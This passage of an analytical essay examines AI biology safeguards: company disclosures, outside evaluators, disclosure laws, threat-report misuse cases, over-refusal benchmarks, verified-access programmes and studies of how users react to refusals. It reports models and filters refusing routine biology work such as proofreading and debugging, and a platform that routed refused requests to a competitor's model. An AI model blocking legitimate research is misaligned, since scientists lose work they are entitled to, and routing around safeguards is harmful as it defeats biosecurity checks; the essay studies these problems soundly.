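An action is evidence of sincerity only if a sincere company is more likely to take it than a cynical one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sincere company would issue a frightening warning 90% of the time and a cynical one 80% of the time. Someone who thought the company equally likely to be sincere or cynical should raise the probability of sincerity from 50% to only 53% after seeing the warning. If a sincere company would publish an embarrassing failure 50% of the time and a cynical one 10% of the time, seeing that disclosure instead should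 raise the probability from 50% to 83%.

Anthropic disclosed a failure of this kind in August 2026. The Next Web reports that for eleven months Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors, recruited by outside vendors, gave feedback on its models. The contractors generated around 133 million exchanges. Many of the vendors had no screening that would have stopped even a low-level attacker. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging.

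Anthropic then used a model to scan the conversations. Staff read all 62 flagged transcripts that didn't come from the company's own teams or planned safety testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company also retroactively raised the risk rating in its February 2026 risk report from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

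A company interested only in its image would be unlikely to have volunteered this. The disclosure also shows how little the February report was worth. Even a careful reader could not have found the gap in it, because nobody writing it had thought of the contractors' platforms as a source of risk.

The warnings may also have cost Anthropic business. In June 2026 the US government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, and the anonymous biologist thinks the company partly brought this on itself by comparing advanced AI to nuclear weapons. If that is right, it is evidence against the view that the warnings are advertising. Anthropic has also loosened the biology safeguards on one public model this year, which is hard to explain if the safeguards are meant to make its models look frightening.

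None of this proves that the warnings are accurate, since a company can be right or wrong about a danger whatever its motives. Evidence about motive matters mostly to readers who have no better way to judge the warnings. Developers can give them one by letting people without a financial motive examine the evidence of the danger.

### Outsiders with inside access

A reviewer invited by a developer can disagree with it publicly, as METR did with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material to check that argument. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." In May, METR (2026) released the original review and an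 updated version, listed the differences between them, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

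The comparison with banks is only partly right. Bank examiners can order a bank to change what it does, whereas METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. METR can publish its findings, though, while examiners keep most of theirs confidential.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A finding delayed until after the next model has come out will change few people's minds.

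People with this kind of access can establish what no published document can, such as whether the unpublished tests exist, whether the scores are right and whether the redactions hide bad news. A biologist might still learn little from the current arrangements, since none of these four organisations specialises in biology. They mostly study how models behave, how models work internally and how far models can act on their own. Their assessors could confirm that Anthropic ran its DNA screening test as described but might not know whether the test was a good one.

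SecureBio has the right expertise and has already reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, so an outside assessment of the biology evidence is feasible. Its rules forbid payment that depends on the result, and it discloses its funding. However, SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* points out that access varies between developers, that companies often decide what evaluators may test, and that nothing obliges a company to act on the evaluators' findings. The paper proposes that the US government require independent biological testing of any model it buys or uses, and protect developers from some legal liability if they submit to testing and fix the problems found.

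Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, can request an external review of the risk reports but did not do so for the August 2026 report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks it should at least do so next time. Anthropic did have an instance of Mythos 5 search internal documents and messages for anything the draft had omitted or misrepresented. The resulting review criticised the company for removing an entire incident when it could have safely published a summary. Anthropic printed the criticism and called it fair, but few sceptics will accept a company's own product as an independent reviewer.

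All these evaluators also look for danger that a company has missed or played down. A reviewer could instead ask whether the evidence supports a restriction as broad as the one in place, which is what a biologist blocked by it would want to know.

### Disclosure by law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their catastrophic-risk frameworks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the role outside evaluators played. They must report serious safety incidents to the state.

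The law lets developers redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of text they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the public version.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. As worded, this covers statements that overstate the risk as well as those that understate it. Overstatement would be difficult to prove, however, because "we can't rule it out" is nearly always true. Federal law may also apply, because the Federal Trade Commission has authority over companies' claims about their safety measures, as noted by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks AI companies' documents.

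New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It is set to take effect at the start of 2027, so it has not yet produced any public documents.

The European Union's code of practice calls for more detail, but the public sees less of it. Developers who sign the code send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, covering the risk assessment and usually an independent evaluation. They publish a summary only if one is needed to deal with the risk. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but the underlying AI Act is binding and provides for fines from August 2026.

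These laws can establish that a developer has a process and faces a penalty for lying about it. They do not ensure that the process is good, and they leave the choice of tests almost entirely to the company. They also barely cover the models that blocked users are most likely to try next. Forkast reports that the White House's AI framework of August 2026 excludes open-weight models from federal security review.

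Anthropic (2026) proposes that governments adopt stronger rules that would require developers to test for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators and keep disclosing results and incidents. Under such a law, publishing a failure would no longer be much evidence of a company's sincerity, because a cynical company would have to publish it too. Readers would still benefit, because more reliable information is more useful to them than a clue about motive.

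### Five cases from the threat report

Evidence that people are trying to misuse a model has to come from real use, because tests show only what the model can do. As far as Anthropic knew, the biology cases in the September 2026 threat report were the first such evidence any private company had made public.

In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicant wanted to find mutations that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application looked like civilian science, but the work would take place at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not sell its models. The platform's developer had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic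 banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on stronger models block such work, so all of it took place on two of Anthropic's weakest models. The company estimates that these models provided mostly clerical help. In the third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed this because the project aimed to weaken the virus.

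These cases provide better evidence than any benchmark does that people hide who they are to get help with sensitive biology. They also show what attackers might do after a refusal, which the argument about substitution depends on. The bird flu researcher settled for a weaker model, so the restriction reduced the help that person got. The chikungunya platform switched to another company's model, so the restriction may have achieved very little in that case.

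The five cases do not establish that anyone was building a weapon. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic's Jacob Klein said the company does not know whether, in the chikungunya case, "the research was meant to be weaponised". The cases also can't directly justify the restrictions on Fable 5, because none of them involved a Fable or Mythos model.

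Outsiders can't check much of this. In the cybercrime cases, Anthropic published web addresses and the names of malicious programs, which other security teams can look for on their own networks. It gave no such details in the biology cases, partly because naming scientists who may have done nothing wrong could put them in danger. That is a good reason, and a different one from information hazards, but either way readers can't check the biology claims.

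Two experts read the threat report before its release. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said it provided real-world evidence for existing concerns. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, a claim Anthropic had been careful not to make. Weber may know things that the company doesn't, but his remark doesn't confirm the evidence, since reviewing a finished report doesn't involve examining the conversations behind it.

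Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such work is. It came closer to a rate when it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and "some with notable dual-use potential". The company did not say how many had that potential. An exact count would give biologists one of the few numbers about the threat that come from real use, and an attacker would learn nothing from it.

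## What the restrictions cost legitimate users

Outsiders can count how often a model refuses requests, but not how many dangerous projects a restriction stops. Anyone with an account can send a model a list of biology tasks and record which ones it declines. The list has to include both harmless and hazardous tasks, because a model could get a perfect score on hazardous tasks alone by refusing everything, or on harmless tasks alone by answering everything.

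A test of this kind gives two error rates: the share of harmless tasks the model refuses (its over-refusal rate) and the share of hazardous tasks it carries out. The two have to be read together, because a model that refused 40% of its tasks at random would refuse about 40% of each set, and its caution would be useless. A model that can tell the two kinds of task apart refuses a much larger share of the hazardous ones. The gap between its refusal rates on hazardous and harmless tasks is a rough measure of how well it does so.

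### Routine work and concealed hazards

In July, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and can open files and run programs. Fourteen experts wrote 107 tasks. The 61 routine ones come from published research, so an agent that refuses one is stricter than the journals that publish such work. One is a request for peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, which antivenom researchers might want. The other 46 tasks are fictional and conceal a hazard, usually in an attached file. One is a request for help producing and purifying a protein, which an agent could identify as toxic only by examining the sequence file.

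The researchers ran every task three times on 16 configurations, each pairing a model with the software that lets it act as an agent. Eight configurations used Claude models, four used GPT models, two used Grok models and two used Gemini models. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, with Claude Opus models refusing most often on both.

Configurations that refused more tasks were not better at telling hazardous tasks from routine ones. Nearly every configuration refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones, which is worse than refusing at random. The configurations that refused the most hazardous tasks also tended to refuse the most routine ones (the correlation was 0.91, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). A developer could have caught more hazards by choosing a stricter configuration, but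 it would also have blocked much more legitimate work.

These results partly reflect how the experts wrote the tasks. The routine ones are full of terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", while the hazardous ones avoid obvious warning words. A filter that reacts to vocabulary was bound to do badly on them, even if it does reasonably well on ordinary traffic, where some dangerous users will be less careful about their wording. The test is good evidence that wording can lead these safeguards to block routine requests and allow hazardous ones, but it doesn't measure how often they make these mistakes in normal use.

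Wintermute and colleagues think that surface wording explains most of the refusals. The correlation doesn't prove this, since configurations could differ in overall strictness for other reasons. The timing of the refusals is stronger evidence, because most came from the provider's filter, which acted before the agent had reasoned about the biology. The filter on GPT-5.5 blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%. The excess of routine refusals also grew from biosafety level 1 to level 3 on the standard scale of laboratory containment, so researchers who work with more dangerous organisms can expect more of these mistakes.

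In a second version of the test, the agents had to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13% when they received the tasks as requests. The researchers think this suggests that reasoning about the biology could work better than screening words. But in one configuration, GPT-5.5 itself also rejected 20% of the routine tasks, so some of the improvement may just come from refusing more tasks of every kind. The filters blocked so many tasks that few actual judgements were left to study, and the researchers call these estimates preliminary.

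Mistaken refusals are especially disruptive for AI agents because a refusal at any step can end the whole task. If each step had a hypothetical 1% chance of a false alarm that ended the task, a 50-step analysis would fail about 40% of the time.

The researchers behind the refusal benchmark have an interest in its result. In *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a summary by LatchBio, one of the two companies behind the test, co-author Patrick Boyle describes the daily experience of using AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration". The researchers have released only two of the 107 tasks, for biosecurity reasons, so outsiders can't judge how routine the tasks described as routine are. They acknowledge that even an ideal agent might refuse some of them.

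### Direct questions

SecureBio used simpler questions and got a more favourable result. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 prompts written by 15 experts with doctorates. Of these, 249 concern catastrophic harm, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens or get around the screening of DNA orders. Another 149 concern legitimate research with notable potential for misuse, such as general methods of engineering viruses. The remaining 144 are harmless, though many deliberately come close to a dangerous subject.

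A model does well if it refuses the first two groups and answers the third. The researchers gave each prompt to 52 models, ten times per model. Three smaller models voted on whether each reply contained what the user had asked for, unless a company's filter had already blocked the request. The table gives results for six of the models, from runs before July 2026.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
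|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 11% to 14% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 2% to 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | about 2% or less |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | about 2% or less |

On this test, stricter models were better at telling hazardous prompts from harmless ones, up to a point. The gap between the refusal rates for the two kinds of prompt is tiny for DeepSeek-V3.1 and more than 80 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, but it falls to about 73 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Compared with Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 refused about six more of the hazardous prompts and at least 14 more of the harmless ones. A developer worried enough about catastrophe might still accept that exchange, but it would have to argue that the six extra refusals mattered. A single catastrophic topic, which the researchers do not name, also accounted for over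 40% of the hazardous prompts that the four strictest models answered. That is roughly six to ten prompts for each model, about the same as the six extra refusals or slightly more.

The harmless prompts that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 refused were mostly close to the boundary with harmful ones. Anthropic's models were also more likely than other companies' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes over-refusal as "a minority failure mode", caused by misjudgements near that boundary and not by blanket refusals. That description is fair for most models, but virologists may work near the boundary all day, so they could be refused often.

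GPT-5.5 refused almost none of the harmless prompts in this test but 44% of the routine tasks in the test for agents. The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A short question usually makes its subject clear, while a research task includes files and technical vocabulary and has many more chances to set off a filter. A developer that quotes only the first figure will seem out of touch to scientists who use its agents.

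Over-refusal rates also depend on how refusals are scored. Marshall and colleagues count a refusal of any of the 149 dual-use prompts as correct because they think general users should not get those answers, though they think verified researchers should. A vaccine researcher who is refused one of these answers suffers a real loss, but the refusal is scored as a success. The low over-refusal rates therefore reflect the full burden on scientists only if those who need the dual-use answers can get them some other way.

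One result suggests that developers can improve safety without making their models less useful. When the researchers retested four models on 2 July, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the hazardous prompts, up from 45.5% in May, while its results on the harmless prompts hardly changed. Google had apparently added a filter between the two tests. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 became more permissive over the same period, by 15 and 12 percentage points respectively. Because of such changes, biologists who found a model helpful in spring could not assume it would behave the same way in summer.

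Developers have begun to report their own results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives its model a score of 64.6% on the hazardous prompts, the second highest of 13 models. Scientists would also need the model's score on the harmless prompts to tell whether it can distinguish the two kinds of prompt or is just cautious.

### What blocked researchers report

Benchmarks don't show what happens to someone's work after a refusal, but the saponin comparison on bede.im gives some indication because Constantinides and Quick recorded the time and cost of each attempt. The refusal from Claude Opus 5.5 cost two cents, about half the price of a complete answer from DeepSeek's open-weight model. The fastest answer took three and a half minutes and the slowest took 27. For these two researchers, who already had several models set up, a wrong refusal was a small expense and an irritation.

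The comparison is weaker evidence about quality. The two open models that beat Claude Opus 5 in Quick's grading did so at their maximum effort setting, while Opus 5 ran one level lower. At the same setting, no open model scored higher than Opus 5, and only one equalled it. Quick also wrote the question and graded the answers. Still, all the answers were competent, which is enough to support the substitution objection in this case.

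Other researchers describe larger losses. In the thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, an OpenAI subscriber recalls relying on Codex, the company's coding agent, to work through the night before a deadline in August. Codex stopped with a warning about biological research, and repeated it when the subscriber asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed. Another person on the thread couldn't get help proofreading a finished manuscript. A US doctoral student in immunology reports being "limited for half of my work". In July, the user who started the thread *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?* complained of being blocked when debugging code and summarising results.

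The subscriber with the deadline also argues that broad biology blocks take some of AI's help away from the scientists with the fewest alternatives. Scientists in Brazil and many other countries already have less computing power, specialised software and laboratory material than their colleagues in rich institutions, and AI could narrow that gap. The subscriber offers no data and does not say outright where they work, but the mechanism is plausible. For example, a virologist in Taiwan writes in the same thread that their university has no institutional account with OpenAI, so researchers there pay for personal ones, which do not qualify for the company's special access.

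These complaints can't establish how often the safeguards go wrong. Suppose ten biologists complain in a month. If one in ten blocked users posts a complaint, about 100 people had a problem, but if one in 10,000 does, about 100,000 did. Calculating a rate would also require the total number of biology requests, which only the company knows. Readers see only the user's summary of a request, so some of the blocks may have been justified. The complaints also leave out people who gave up without complaining, or who stopped asking a model about biology because they expected a refusal.

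Until developers use their own records to publish how often restrictions block legitimate users, complaints are most useful for revealing types of failure that nobody thought to test for, such as an agent stopping in the middle of the night.

### Access for verified researchers

Developers' main remedy is verified access. Anthropic has offered a version since 2025, when it let some customers use models without its classifiers after manually reviewing whether their organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and kept information secure. The 2026 programmes are more formal.

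OpenAI has two access programmes for biology research. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its standard models, and *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* covers a separate family of models for biologists. The company opened the second programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026).

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is newer and less well documented. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the company was working with the US government on a way for life scientists to use its Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants. The programme was invite-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*, a vendor's guide. By November, organisations could apply through the programme to use Mythos 5.2, according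 to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a software directory listing. Mythos 5.2 is the same model as the public Fable 5.2, but without the biology and cyber safeguards.

| Programme | Who can qualify | What approval unlocks | What stays restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology | Organisations with a biology research purpose | Standard models for biology work | Any use outside the approved application |
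| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Organisations with a business agreement | An older Rosalind model for everyday research | The newest model; stricter monitoring applies |
| GPT-Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass a further review | The newest Rosalind model | Sharing access with outside users |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | GPT-Rosalind in ChatGPT and Codex | Direct access for the laboratory's own software |
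| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Approved life sciences organisations | Mythos models | Not set out in Anthropic's August announcement |

Approval doesn't remove every safeguard. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a related scheme for select institutions, offers a "less restricted version" of the company's services. Each GPT-Rosalind tier has its own biological safeguards, but OpenAI doesn't list what they block, so applicants can't tell beforehand whether approval will solve the problem. Marshall and colleagues propose a clearer rule, under which verified researchers would get answers to dual-use questions, but only biosecurity specialists who passed much closer vetting would get answers to catastrophic ones.

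Users who think a block is mistaken have few ways to contest it. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* suggests narrowing the request and leaving out procedural details, then using the thumbs-down button. If the company repeatedly blocks a clearly benign request, the user can write to customer support with the time, the model and the exact message. The advice on rewording is practical, but awkward when the safeguard already seems to depend too much on wording. Scientists also often need the procedural details.

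Organisations that are denied access to GPT-Rosalind must follow the instructions in their decision notice or contact the same support service. OpenAI doesn't mention an independent reviewer or a deadline for a reply. Approved customers have little more protection, because the trusted-access terms let OpenAI suspend them without a refund whenever it thinks safety or its business requires it, "in its sole discretion". Anthropic's August announcement doesn't mention appeals. None of this is close to the revision and appeal that Daniels and Sabin wanted from health insurers.

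The restrictions most clearly disadvantage people without a suitable organisation behind them. An independent scientist can't apply to OpenAI's programmes, and neither can a doctoral student with a personal account, even if the department pays for it. The academic plan for individual laboratories is available only in the United States, and each laboratory needs its own approval. Universities elsewhere can seek an institutional agreement.

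Anthropic's treatment of academics shows that verifying users can achieve little if it doesn't change the safeguards applied to them. In August, the company offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world. Applicants had to prove that they led a research group at an academic or non-profit institution. Biologists and chemists who did so were still limited to Opus models, because the Fable models continued to block professional biology.

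### Precision, privacy and fairness

Verifying users can make a restriction much more precise. In the earlier worked example, a classifier blocked 9.5 of ten malicious requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. Suppose verified researchers sent 60% of those harmless requests and one attacker in ten got verified. Exempting verified users would let through 60,000 of the harmless requests, and the classifier would still block about 8.6 malicious ones. It would then block about 4,700 harmless requests for each malicious one, down from about 10,500.

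Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much each block costs the user. If each block costs $10, the exemption saves users $600,000. For a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the exemption is then worthwhile only if the chance that answering a malicious request leads to that catastrophe is below about 1 in 1.6 million. If each block costs a professional laboratory $1,000, that threshold rises to about 1 in 16,000. Verification is therefore easiest to justify for researchers who lose a lot when a model refuses, provided attackers can't easily pass the check.

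Some attackers may easily pass an employment check. Such a check separates professionals from the general public, which helps if novices are the main threat, but it does much less against a trained scientist with a real job and a plausible project. The biology cases in Anthropic's September threat report all involved working scientists.

OpenAI tries to deal with this by making the customer responsible for its own staff. It asks organisations applying for trusted access to attest that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats and a named person who oversees access. They must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover certain legal costs if someone uses the access in breach of the terms. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI also asks for strict access controls and "enterprise-grade security systems", according to its *Life sciences access*. These are sensible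 precautions against a stolen account or a rogue employee, but they make verification less fair to small organisations, because a pharmaceutical company probably has most of them already and a four-person laboratory probably doesn't.

Even users who qualify give up some privacy. Applicants must describe their intended work, and a scientist may not want to reveal an unpublished idea to a company that is moving into biological research. OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, but it warns that enterprise privacy arrangements don't automatically apply to the academic plan. Checking individuals would mean collecting more personal data. When Anthropic revised its identity checks for consumers in June, Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reported that the company might store a scan of an identity document, a photo or video, and a template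 of the user's face. That policy applied to ordinary subscribers, not the life sciences programme, but verifying independent biologists would probably require something similar.

Some researchers would gladly accept vetting. A doctoral student on OpenAI's forum, who had already supplied identification, proposed a yearly check that could draw on academic transcripts, grant numbers, publications and a background check. The student acknowledged that background checks would be harder for colleagues outside the United States. A supervisor's confirmation or a record of published work might serve better where an American company would struggle to check official records.

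Developers can verify individuals when they choose to. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*, people on ordinary personal plans can apply for one of the three levels of access in its computer security verification programme. The company may have good reason to be stricter about biology, where one mistaken approval could contribute to an epidemic. But that risk is a better reason to give individuals a lower tier with closer monitoring than to give them nothing, since a lone immunologist asking about gene regulation needs much less access than a company designing viral vectors.

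Many of the blocked requests that users complain about should not require verification. Proofreading a manuscript and debugging ordinary analysis code belong with the questions that SecureBio thinks a model should answer for everyone. If a developer makes these users apply for access, they have to fill out paperwork because of its classifier's mistakes, and those who can't apply remain blocked. A better classifier helps all of them without collecting identity documents, which is one reason Anthropic spent part of the summer retraining Fable 5's classifier to let more benign biology through. Only the smaller group whose legitimate work overlaps with what an attacker would want to know would then need verification.

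## Experiments on how users react to refusals

Even a much better classifier will sometimes block harmless work, so developers still have to decide what a blocked user sees. They can give a reason, suggest something safer, or answer in general terms without the sensitive details. Researchers have compared these options in experiments and in records of real conversations.

Joel Wester and colleagues ran one of the first experiments in 2024. Short denials with no reason frustrated people more than denials that gave more information or suggested an alternative, as Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) recount in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. People also found the short denials less useful, appropriate and relevant.

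### Five ways to reply

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested three of Wester's refusal styles and a new one. In the study, 480 people in the United States each rated eight chatbot replies. They read a question and a motive to imagine having for asking it, then saw a reply that GPT-4o had written in advance. One question asked for interesting experiments with household chemicals. Some participants imagined being a science teacher planning a lesson, and others imagined wanting to set off a dangerous reaction.

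The replies came in five styles. A full answer gave everything the question asked for. A bare refusal declined in one sentence, and an explained refusal added the reason. A redirection declined but offered safer, related information. A partial answer discussed the topic only in generalities that nobody could act on. Each participant saw four full answers and one of each other style, and rated every reply on seven-point scales. The table gives the average difference in ratings between each style and a full answer.

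| Style | Satisfaction | Seemed transparent | Ethically appropriate | Would use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | −1.41 | −0.94 | −0.62 | −1.21 | +1.11 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | −1.10 | −1.45 | −2.19 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −1.77 | −1.71 | −2.25 | +2.27 |
| Bare refusal | −3.45 | −2.63 | −2.36 | −2.98 | +2.85 |

Participants liked full answers best and bare refusals least. Partial answers came closest to full ones, adding about 60% less frustration than bare refusals did. Explaining a refusal also helped, recovering 58% of what a bare refusal lost in transparency ratings but only 22% of what it lost in satisfaction. The smaller gain in satisfaction is roughly what one would expect, since the person still doesn't get the answer.

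These penalties may be larger than those a developer would see for questions that sound dangerous. Zheng and colleagues chose questions that sound innocent, such as how vaccines work or what the benefits of a balanced diet are, so a refusal would be puzzling. The saponin question also sounded innocent, so the results may apply fairly well to false positives of that kind. However, the participants were playing a role and had no work of their own to lose.

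### Whether the user's motive matters

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the motive behind a question had a negligible effect on how people rated the reply. For satisfaction, η² (an effect size that runs from 0 to 1) was 0.000 for motive and 0.733 for the match between the reply and the participant's expectations. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because participants rated the match and their satisfaction at the same time, and someone annoyed by a reply will probably also report that it wasn't what they expected.

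In a more detailed analysis, Zheng and colleagues allowed the effect of each response style to vary with the user's motive, and they concluded that refusals bothered people with harmful motives more than people with harmless ones. But their model also included a separate penalty for replies that did not suit the motive, and by design every refusal of a harmless request incurred it. With that penalty added back, the published coefficients imply the opposite. Satisfaction with a bare refusal is about 0.7 points lower for people with harmless motives than for those with harmful ones, and its rated appropriateness is about 1.1 points lower. For explained refusals, both gaps are about 0.6 points. For partial answers, satisfaction hardly differs between the two groups.

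A second effect cancelled this one, so motive seemed not to matter on average. People with a harmful motive were about 0.3 points less satisfied with full answers, perhaps because they thought the chatbot should have refused. So people seem to mind a refusal more when they have done nothing to deserve it, as is true of nearly everyone a biology classifier blocks.

Participants with harmful motives much preferred a full answer to any refusal. Developers can't use user satisfaction alone to decide what to block, because attackers are also satisfied when they get what they want.

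### How often the model refuses

People in the Zheng experiment saw each kind of refusal only once. Nahar and colleagues studied how people react to repeated refusals and whether they prefer a refusal to a wrong answer. Their 599 participants, also in the United States, each read 18 questions and replies. The questions were about everyday matters that invite mistaken beliefs, such as whether to wash chicken before cooking it. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two each, and two groups saw four each. Of the remaining replies, which the researchers had fact-checked, half were true and half were false.

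The AI began every refusal by saying that it was unable to answer. In one of the two-refusal groups and one of the four-refusal groups, it also explained that it either could not find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

| Group | True answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
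| Two, unexplained | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two, explained | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four, unexplained | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four, explained | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction with it by 0.68 points when there were two refusals (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.90). When there were four, the gain was 0.18 points, and the interval included zero (−0.04 to 0.39). The difference between the two gains was statistically significant. Even with two refusals, satisfaction was more than a point lower for explained refusals than for false answers.

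The experiment can't quite establish that an explanation stops working once refusals become common. It used only two reasons, so people in the four-refusal group read each one twice and may have tired of the repeated wording rather than the refusals. If a developer shows the same notice every time it blocks a request, people who are blocked repeatedly will encounter both.

Four refusals in 18 replies is a rate of 22%, half the rate at which GPT-5.5 refused routine research tasks in the test of AI agents. If the pattern that Nahar and colleagues found also holds for safety refusals, explanations would be least helpful to the scientists who are blocked most often, and only reducing mistaken blocks would help them much.

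At the end of the session, participants who had seen refusals with explanations viewed AI refusals in general less negatively, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. This effect did not clearly depend on how many refusals they had seen. Nahar and colleagues present this analysis as exploratory. The result may mean that giving a reason can improve people's opinion of refusals even when it no longer makes each one less annoying.

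### A wrong answer or none

In all four groups that saw refusals, people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, by 1.1 to 1.8 points. On a five-point scale of accuracy, participants rated false answers about 3.1 and true ones about 3.9, so on average they noticed that something was wrong with the false answers and still preferred them to refusals.

Nahar and colleagues also asked the same people whether it is more ethical for an AI system to refuse than to risk giving false information, and their average agreement was 4.1 out of 5. People can evidently approve of refusing as a policy even if they dislike nearly every refusal they get.

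Nahar and colleagues found no sign that refusing some questions makes a model seem more careful and its other answers more trustworthy, as a developer might hope. Participants' accuracy ratings for both true and false answers were about the same whether or not the system had refused other questions. They also did not think the system was more confident in its answers when it had refused others.

Refusals did not noticeably damage the system's reputation. Participants rated the system overall on 13 items, such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. The system that never refused scored 0.09 points higher than the ones that did (95% interval −0.10 to 0.28), and explanations changed the overall score by 0.01. This is somewhat reassuring for developers, but half of the answers in every group were false, so participants may have had a low opinion of the system even without refusals. Refusals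 could have a larger effect on how people rate a model they depend on and generally find excellent.

Nahar and colleagues also found that ratings varied with users' need for cognitive closure, which is how much someone wants definite answers and dislikes uncertainty. People who scored high on it rated the system that never refused 0.41 points above the others. They were also somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones. The users who most want a model to answer everything may therefore benefit most from its caution, at least when the caution concerns accuracy.

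### Votes and real conversations

All of these refusals were for lack of information, and people may react differently when a model cites danger. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, compared the two kinds of refusal using nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two AI models and vote for the better reply. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a program that sorted the rest with 88% accuracy.

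Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons and lost or tied the rest. Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to current prices, won 16%. Refusals on ethical or safety grounds won 8%, and only 4% against ordinary answers. If the same holds for biology, the experiment by Nahar and colleagues tested the kind of refusal that people mind less.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because users get the two kinds of refusal when they ask different questions. A model that can't look up today's gold price is often compared with another model that can't either. The refusals also weren't randomly assigned, and Chatbot Arena users are there to compare models, so they may judge an unhelpful one more harshly than other people would.

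Pasch also found that users responded better to ethical refusals when the request was clearly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and fitted the question. Both findings favour calibrated refusal, which means refusing in proportion to a request's actual risk. They also suggest that users will respond better to a notice that mentions what they asked about than to a generic one.

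Models in the study sometimes voiced an ethical concern and then did the task anyway. These replies won 38% of the time, slightly more often than ordinary answers. Users apparently dislike refusals because they don't get the answer, not because the model raises a concern.

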